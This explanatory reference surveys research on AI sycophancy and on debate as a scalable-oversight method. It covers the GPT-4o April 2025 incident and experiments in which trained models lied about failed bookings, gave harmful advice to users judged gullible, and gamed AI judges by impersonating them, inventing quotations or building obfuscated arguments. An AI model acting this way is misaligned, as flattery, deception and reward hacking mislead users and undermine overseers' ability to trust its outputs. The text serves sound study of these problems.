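In the persuasion experiments, jurors and voters judged a model that had instructions to argue a case. People who use a chatbot for everyday help also act as judges when they rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can train models on those ratings. One likely result is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

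When a user already believes a wrong answer, a sycophantic model only has to agree. Misleading the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment took skilled arguments, because those evaluators had no stake in the answers and earned more for correct verdicts. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since users are often right. But if a model gives opposite answers to the same question depending on what the user thinks, at least one of them is wrong, and researchers can see that without the gold labels they need to find persuasive defenses of wrong answers.

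Users' clicks also differ from paid annotators' ratings. Annotators usually follow instructions and rate replies to somebody else's question, whereas a user may be rating advice about their own marriage and has no duty to check it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. With users, it can use the conversation so far, and sometimes memories of earlier ones, to adapt to the person.

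### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

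In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, from May 2, describes training by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

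A new signal can have this effect without dominating the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. Training on the main signal alone favors the candid reply. If clicks count half as much as the main signal, the two replies tie at 10.5, and if clicks count any more than that, training favors the flattering reply.

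Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as math, coding and personality, looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call."

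The A/B tests counted thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. They were a weak check because the new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so good results could mean either that the model had improved or that it had learned to please users. The testers' vague unease was the only sign of a problem.

OpenAI afterward promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with honesty or personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had promised to change how it used feedback by giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes meant to reduce sycophancy.

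### What the incident can show about its cause

The incident shows that a large company's review process can approve a noticeably sycophantic model, and that favorable user ratings can contribute to that decision. It is much weaker evidence that the new thumbs signal caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Isolating the signal's effect would require comparing the same model trained with and without it, and neither account reports such a test.

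The earlier GPT-4o also showed some sycophancy. Myra Cheng and other researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon later ran experiments with a November 2024 version, using replies in which it sided with people whom a large online community had judged to be in the wrong. The April update therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency.

Williams and colleagues mention that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. This suggests that such optimization may contribute to the harm, but those platforms may also attract more vulnerable people or have weaker safeguards, differences that an experiment can hold constant.

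### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran such an experiment with users simulated by language models. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. The simulated users talked with it and rated its replies, and the researchers used the best-rated and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples for the next round of training. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

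There were four environments:

- **Therapy talk.** A user wants support for something harmful, such as a chef who is tempted to take heroin before a food critic's visit.
- **Booking assistance.** A user asks for a reservation, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- **Action advice.** A user is undecided about a risky step, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. If the user takes the step, the simulation makes it feel good at first, which can improve later ratings.
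- **Political questions.** A user's wording reveals their opinion on a political issue.

Before training, the model behaved properly in nearly all cases, with some exceptions in action advice. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling the chef that a small hit was "a great idea". It also told users that their failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

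Only some of these behaviors are simple agreement, as when the model endorsed the chef's existing wish for heroin. The false booking confirmation is a lie about something the user can't check, much like the invented evidence in the courtroom experiment. In action advice, the model influenced an undecided person and received higher ratings afterward.

In these first runs, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful behavior. That the model learned to behave harmfully is therefore not very surprising, though Williams and colleagues hadn't expected it to happen so quickly, because the model almost never behaved this way before training. A more realistic test would include mostly users who reward good advice.

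### Misleading two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy-talk users gameable. They gave the model notes on each user's history, which contained clues to the user's character. The trained model gave harmful advice to the gameable users and behaved normally with everyone else.

In one example, two versions of a cook called Mateo use exactly the same words to describe shouting at his staff and his wife. When Mateo's notes suggested he was independent, the model advised him to explore the causes of his anger. When they suggested he was gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

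An invented example shows why such a small group is enough.

| Model's behavior | Approval from the other 98% | Approval from the gameable 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 20% | 69.0% |
| Harmful with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Ratings would fall sharply if the model harmed everyone, but harming only the gameable users raises them by 1.4 points and gives other users no reason to complain. In an A/B test, a model that harms only those users would look slightly better than the honest one.

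The model needs a way to tell users apart. In further tests with half the users gameable, Williams and colleagues found signs that it could do this from arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or a user's reply to its first answer, though it was a little less accurate in some of these tests. Biddulph and Carroll later built the same incentive into Targeted Sycophancy, their test of whether optimized prompts reveal such strategies.

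### Safeguards that backfired

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up to 75% of it. Filtering the conversations with another model, GPT-4o-mini, worked somewhat better. The filter removed conversations it classified as harmful before they could be used as good examples. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point scale, but none was clearly best.

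In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the filtered model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a short film or trailer first. The user might never question this advice, whereas they would have discovered a fake booking at the door.

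In therapy talk, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests largely missed the damage. On a benchmark that tests whether models adopt users' wrong answers, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after therapy-talk training with 2% gameable users. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to therapy-talk training, the score improved to 0.06, although the model still encouraged harmful behavior. General benchmarks don't contain the cues that trigger this encouragement. A developer could search for the problem in conversations like those used in training, but outside testers usually don't have them.

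Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward such replies. They argue that the incentive would exist even if the share were very small.

### Measuring sycophancy, from 2023 to 2026

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided early evidence that human judgments reward agreement. They found that chatbots would abandon correct answers when users questioned them, and that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models, the reward models trained on such preferences, sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. These judgments came from recruited annotators, so replacing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with annotators' ratings doesn't remove the problem.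 Williams and colleagues add that nobody knows how much sycophancy comes from training on human judgments and how much comes from the text models first learned from.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran Sharma and colleagues' tests and several others on GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, the model sided with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on three sets of two-choice questions, where 50% would mean the user's view had no influence. Naveed and Fain also gave the model three system prompts, which told it to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic.

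| Instructions | Accepts the user's framing | Says both sides of a quarrel are right | Correct after repeated challenges | Warmer feedback after "I really like" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 82% | 65% |
| None | 50% | 25% | 60% | 95% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 41% | 45% | 92% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 63% | 9% | 90% |

The second column of figures shows how often the model told both people in a conflict that they were not at fault, after reading 1,591 conflicts described once from each person's side. For the last column, the model commented on the same work with and without a remark that the user liked the work, and 50% would mean that the remark made no difference.

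All four versions scored 53–54% on a general knowledge test without pressure from a user, so the wrong answers under challenge don't reflect missing knowledge. Sycophancy is also more than one trait, since the model with no instructions was the most easily swayed by "I really like" but kept far more of its correct answers under pressure than the strongly sycophantic version did.

GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and OpenAI has since released newer ones. For a broader comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. They found no clear trend toward more sycophancy in newer models. In its own assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, which is encouraging but does not include a rate of sycophancy.

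### Advice about a quarrel

Agreement can also change how users see their own behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice, and the models affirmed the advice seekers' actions 49% more often. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, choosing posts where the community had said yes. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

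They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to affirm people about as often as commercial models do, or not to.

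Participants who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read a critical one, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

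These experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of telling people they are right with the effect of telling them they are wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgment, since the community had judged the posters to be in the wrong.

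Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study in a letter to *Science*. Meng called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of reinforcement signals from users (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. A close friend might be more supportive than a stranger on Reddit, or more willing to criticize. Cheng and colleagues chose outsiders with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users expect neutral advice from AI.

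### How much agreement people want

Participants in all three experiments preferred the sycophantic replies and rated them 9–15% higher in quality. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three more experiments, with 3,285 people and four political topics, in which people likewise chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged their views.

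But making a normal chatbot more sycophantic doesn't seem to make people like it more. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, participants rated the model without special instructions 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, and the objective version 3.76 and 3.73. Ratings for the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those for the model without special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

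These results are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to what users like best. If so, a company that trained on average ratings would have little reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic, but would lose approval by making it less so. Averages can still hide a minority of users who want far more agreement, and the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit this group.

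None of this proves that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and their objective version may also have sounded colder. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann give the strongest evidence that sycophantic advice is not always harmful. They had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, giving money away and updating beliefs. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one.

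The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, which narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with correct answers, it made participants' decisions more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

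This is probably because a biased adviser can still mention something useful that a person hadn't considered. A more sycophantic version reduced the moderating effect, but even that version didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because most real quarrels and health worries are more personal than these tasks, and Cheng and colleagues didn't include a group who decided without advice.

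Two smaller studies found worse effects on problems with known answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to fix machine-learning programs with four planted errors each. Every student used one chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. With the endorsing chatbot, they corrected fewer misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

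The political experiments help separate flattery from persuasion. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, whereas people enjoyed the conversations mainly because the chatbots validated them. Training a chatbot on enjoyment could therefore make it agree warmly without changing many people's attitudes. The risk to people's beliefs is greater when the model also gives them selected evidence for what they already think.

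### Whether people notice

People can recognize sycophancy when researchers ask them about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes Reddit users who look for sycophancy on their own by comparing replies from different chatbots or checking one chatbot's answers for inconsistencies.

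Without such prompting, many people miss it. Most of the students debugging programs noticed no difference between the two chatbots and rated them equally helpful and reliable. In a preprint of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants were about as likely to call the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair as they were the critical one. In the political experiments, people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

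Knowing that chatbots flatter may not be enough to protect users. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the Stanford study, says in UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* that users are aware of the flattery but not of how it makes them more self-centered and dogmatic. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. The first group trusted the reply less but was influenced just as much. The replies had the strongest effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

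## Debate as help for the judge

In Cai and colleagues' study, warning judges about persuasive explanations hardly helped them. Debate is meant to help the judge by adding a second model, about as capable as the first, to argue against it and point out its mistakes.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains what the other loses.

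The judge may only need to settle the one point on which the debaters still disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a long change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

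Debate may also cancel some persuasion exploits. Suppose confident prose adds 5 points to a judge's rating of any argument, and a genuine quotation adds 2. A judge who reads one argument at a time and accepts anything above 4 will accept confident prose with no evidence. If two opponents both write confidently, the 5 points cancel, and the one with the quotation wins by 2. But this works only if both sides can use the exploit equally well.

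### Hidden stories and checked quotations

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of debate with language models. It used stories from QuALITY, the reading task that Wen and colleagues also used. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, never saw the story. The debaters could quote from it, and software checked that the quotations were real. They were also told to point out when an opponent offered no quotations.

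| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. In this and similar experiments, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When people played the consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had reason to quote.

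The most surprising result was that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive without telling them which answers were correct, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Heavy selection for a judge's approval ruined the results in the best-of-n example at the start of this reference, where only one side was selecting. In these debates both sides selected, and the side defending the right answer had better arguments to choose from.

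This probably depended on the quotation checker, which kept Khan and colleagues' debaters from passing off invented quotations as real, though they could still quote selectively. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment also became more persuasive, but largely by inventing evidence that nobody could check.

### Where the benefit shrinks

A judge who can't see the story learns about it from the debaters' quotations, so some of the improvement comes simply from reading parts of the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without this information gap, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results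 were mixed when both had the same information.

Assigning the consultant's side at random also puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because a real adviser is usually right more than half the time. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and math and found that it beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The successful pairings included Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.5 is only slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, so this is limited evidence about whether debate would help a person judge a far more capable system.

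In replies to readers, Elasky and colleagues explain that they scored judges separately on right and wrong answers because consultancy can make a judge more likely to agree with whatever it is told, as can the explanations in Cai and colleagues' study.

### Training against an opponent

These experiments used debate to help a judge decide, but the original proposal was to use it for training. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on questions about QuALITY passages with debaters assigned to either side.

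Two years later, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate could prevent reward hacking. Their model learned to reward hack on math problems when a weaker AI judge scored its solutions without help. In the debate version, the model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

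Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas accuracy without Bob declined. This second benefit matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Without Bob, Alice learned crude persuasion exploits. She inserted comments impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own replies shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not use these exploits late in debate training, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

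Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training could delay reward hacking by itself, but it doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

### When the critic fools the judge

Bob learned exploits of his own. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques kept getting longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 50 to 150 words, which also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. They now expect critics to fool the judge unless something restrains them. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because his reward depended on it.

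In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. They keep only Alice's first answer when training ends, so Bob's honesty matters only through its effect on her. This is a reasonable justification as long as Bob's attacks work better on wrong solutions than on right ones. If he wins every time, Alice gets the same reward whether or not she is right.

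In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026, *Research update*) found that, with a weak judge, debate training produced more accurate solutions than single-model training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it sometimes called a solution correct in its first reply and then attacked it in its last, when the other side could no longer answer. The researchers trained only once with each method and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the single-model ones.

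Only the critic has the advantage of speaking last, so its exploits don't cancel out. Giving Alice a rebuttal can help. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to the stronger judge's level, although her replies were full of capital letters and accusations too.

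Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also found that extra rounds made judges harder to exploit on programming, puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting the critic's arguments as well as the solver's worked only slightly better than keeping the critic fixed. But Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from fixed critics and concluded that training both sides together is essential. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-n is a light form of optimization, while a model trained with long reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the weaknesses of any fixed opponent.

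Another result from Kenton and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that truth is easier to defend. They trained Bob with access to the correct answers and rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. He learned to recognize correct solutions well when that was his only task, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have been too stubborn or inconsistent to give him useful feedback.

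### Scoring a library

Imitative generalization needs a human prior for the whole hypothesis Z, so it would use debate on a much larger object than a math solution. If Z were as large as a library, people would see only a few statements at a time, perhaps by questioning a network that produces them on request. In his 2021 notes *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving asks how people could then put a single probability on all of Z.

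Read literally, P(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. Suppose Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely. Then

P(Z) = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. But if all 1,000 statements express the same fact in different words, they are true or false together, and P(Z) is 0.99. And if somebody has mixed in exactly ten false statements at random, each statement is still 99% likely, but P(Z) is zero.

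A judge who checked the statements one by one would find no difference between the three cases. On the search's logarithmic scale, the first two differ by about 10 points. The reassuring snow rule beat the shape rule by only 6 points, so a mistake about how statements depend on each other could easily change which hypothesis wins.

Irving explains why the statements can't be sorted into groups that say the same thing, with the groups treated as independent. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" can turn into "Tomatoes are usually red" through a long series of small changes. Neighboring statements in the series are almost equivalent, but the first and last are unrelated, and there is no natural place to draw a line between groups. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that researchers had already built a language model that produced such chains of intermediate sentences,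 although some chains flipped from one meaning to its opposite along the way.

A dishonest debater could exploit this confusion. If ten versions of the husky statement each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is also about 90%. A debater who wanted to discredit Z could present them as independent and claim that this chance was 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Irving calls such tactics "lying with statistics."

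Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, suggested letting two models debate P(Z) itself. Suppose one model estimates P(Z) as 10⁻³⁰, with a probability of 10⁻¹³ for the first half of Z and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other gives the same probability for the first half but 10⁻¹¹ for the second, so its estimate of P(Z) is 10⁻²⁴. They then split the second half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog."

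The judge must still decide how likely that sentence is given everything else in Z. Shah thought this could be an ordinary debate in which both sides quote from a long document. Irving replied that neither of them knew what such a debate would look like or whether a person could follow it.

### Three statements, two at a time

People often assess a complicated body of claims, such as a book, by thinking about a few claims together. Irving hoped that something similar would work for Z. The n-way assumption is that one can calculate P(Z) from the probabilities that small groups of n statements are all true. People would estimate these probabilities, and a computer would combine them.

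*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. In a slightly modified version of the example, somebody rolls the die in secret, and each statement has the form "the roll was X or Y."

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| Chance that any one is true | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that any two are both true | 1/4 | 1/4 |
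| Chance that all three are true | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first set, any two statements are both true only if the roll was 1, which makes the third true as well. In the second set, each pair requires a different roll, so the three can't all be true. Both sets have the same single and pairwise probabilities, so no formula that uses only those can give the right answer for both.

A dishonest debater might want the judge to accept a Z that contains the second set. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how the debater could cite the pairwise probabilities as evidence that all three statements might be true. The probabilities would all be correct, and a judge who looked at two statements at a time would find nothing wrong.

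An honest opponent can answer by putting the three statements side by side, but the same trick can be hidden in a larger group. For example, eleven statements could describe ten coin tosses. Ten of them each say that a different toss landed heads, and the last says that the number of heads was odd. Any ten of these statements have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being true, and the same holds if the last statement says "even" instead. But all eleven can be true only in the "even" version, because ten is even. A judge who could consider ten statements at once would still be unable to use their probabilities to tell the two versions apart.

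Here too the honest debater has a short reply, since anybody can see that ten is even. The danger is a contradiction with no short explanation. Shah suggested either preventing debaters from using the assumption where it fails or increasing n as AI systems become more capable. Irving thought that a looser version of the assumption might be enough if researchers knew how it could fail and allowed a margin for error. Engineers, for example, can prove limits on the rounding error in computer calculations that hold even for inputs chosen to make the error large, but nobody has proved such a limit for Z.

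Contradictions can also span separate debates. In an example Irving takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A debater could defend the stimulus in one debate and the minimum wage in another without contradicting itself in either. Evan Hubinger suggested letting opponents cite what the same model would have said about a different question. This would expose the contradiction if someone can summarize it briefly enough for a person to judge.

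### Flaws that neither side can find

Even when people can understand every step of an argument, the argument may be too long to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version would be far too long to write out. Debate was supposed to solve this by having the opponent go straight to the faulty step, which works only if the opponent can find it.

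*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with people who argued about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano selected judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant partway through. Barnes and Christiano fixed these problems by requiring explicit claims and adding cross-examination. In the version for AI systems, an opponent can question a copy of the debater that was saved earlier and has no access to the rest of the debate, so any change of meaning shows up as an inconsistency.

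Researchers who studied debate couldn't fix a problem they call obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument contains a few false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number far too large for the debaters to factor. A quick mathematical test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

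Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a claim A that is equally likely to be true or false, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F." Exactly one of these is false, whether or not A is true. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each assertion again the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

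A judge who checks one random step of a long, flawed argument will almost certainly find that step correct. A sound argument with 1,024 steps looks much the same to the judge when a dishonest opponent insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. A judge who rejected all such arguments would reject many true conclusions, while one who accepted them all would accept false ones.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where the honest debater might know from experience that an approach was suspicious but be unable to explain why. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

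Models learn some things from patterns in data, and there may be no short argument for them. Barnes and Christiano suggested that learning the prior might handle this kind of knowledge better than debate. But estimating P(Z) for a Z large enough to hold this knowledge would probably require debate, so obfuscated arguments could be a problem there too.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

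Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the honest side to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true.

1. Bob has already given a probability for the claim under discussion. Alice says whether it is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
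3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A computer draws a true-or-false value for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

Alice's basic reward is z − p if she said "too low" and p − z if she said "too high," where p is Bob's earlier probability and z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the final round, a person's judgment of a small claim replaces the computer's draw.

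Suppose Alice argues that a number has no factors by dividing the possible values of its smallest factor into four ranges and claiming that each is empty. Both players know that exactly one range contains the factor, but neither knows which one. Bob therefore says that each range is 75% likely to be empty. If Alice says that 75% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, she would have to know which range contains the factor, and therefore which of her own claims is false.

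Bob can also give the original claim a probability of zero, because his estimates imply that exactly one range is not empty. It is therefore essential to state how the subclaims depend on each other, which the pairwise probabilities in the die example left out. In the theorem, part of the computation this requires from Bob grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can present only a few at a time.

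### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem makes two promises. The first concerns an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims. If her argument is also stable, she earns on average at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. Here d is the depth of the debate, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. The second promise is that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward to

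(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by computing more. Lying therefore costs Alice money, so to speak, even if her arguments are obfuscated.

The rewards can be very small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.004. Later rounds count more than earlier ones to make this incentive reliable, so even if Bob has kept up a lie for several rounds, he still loses more from it than he gained.

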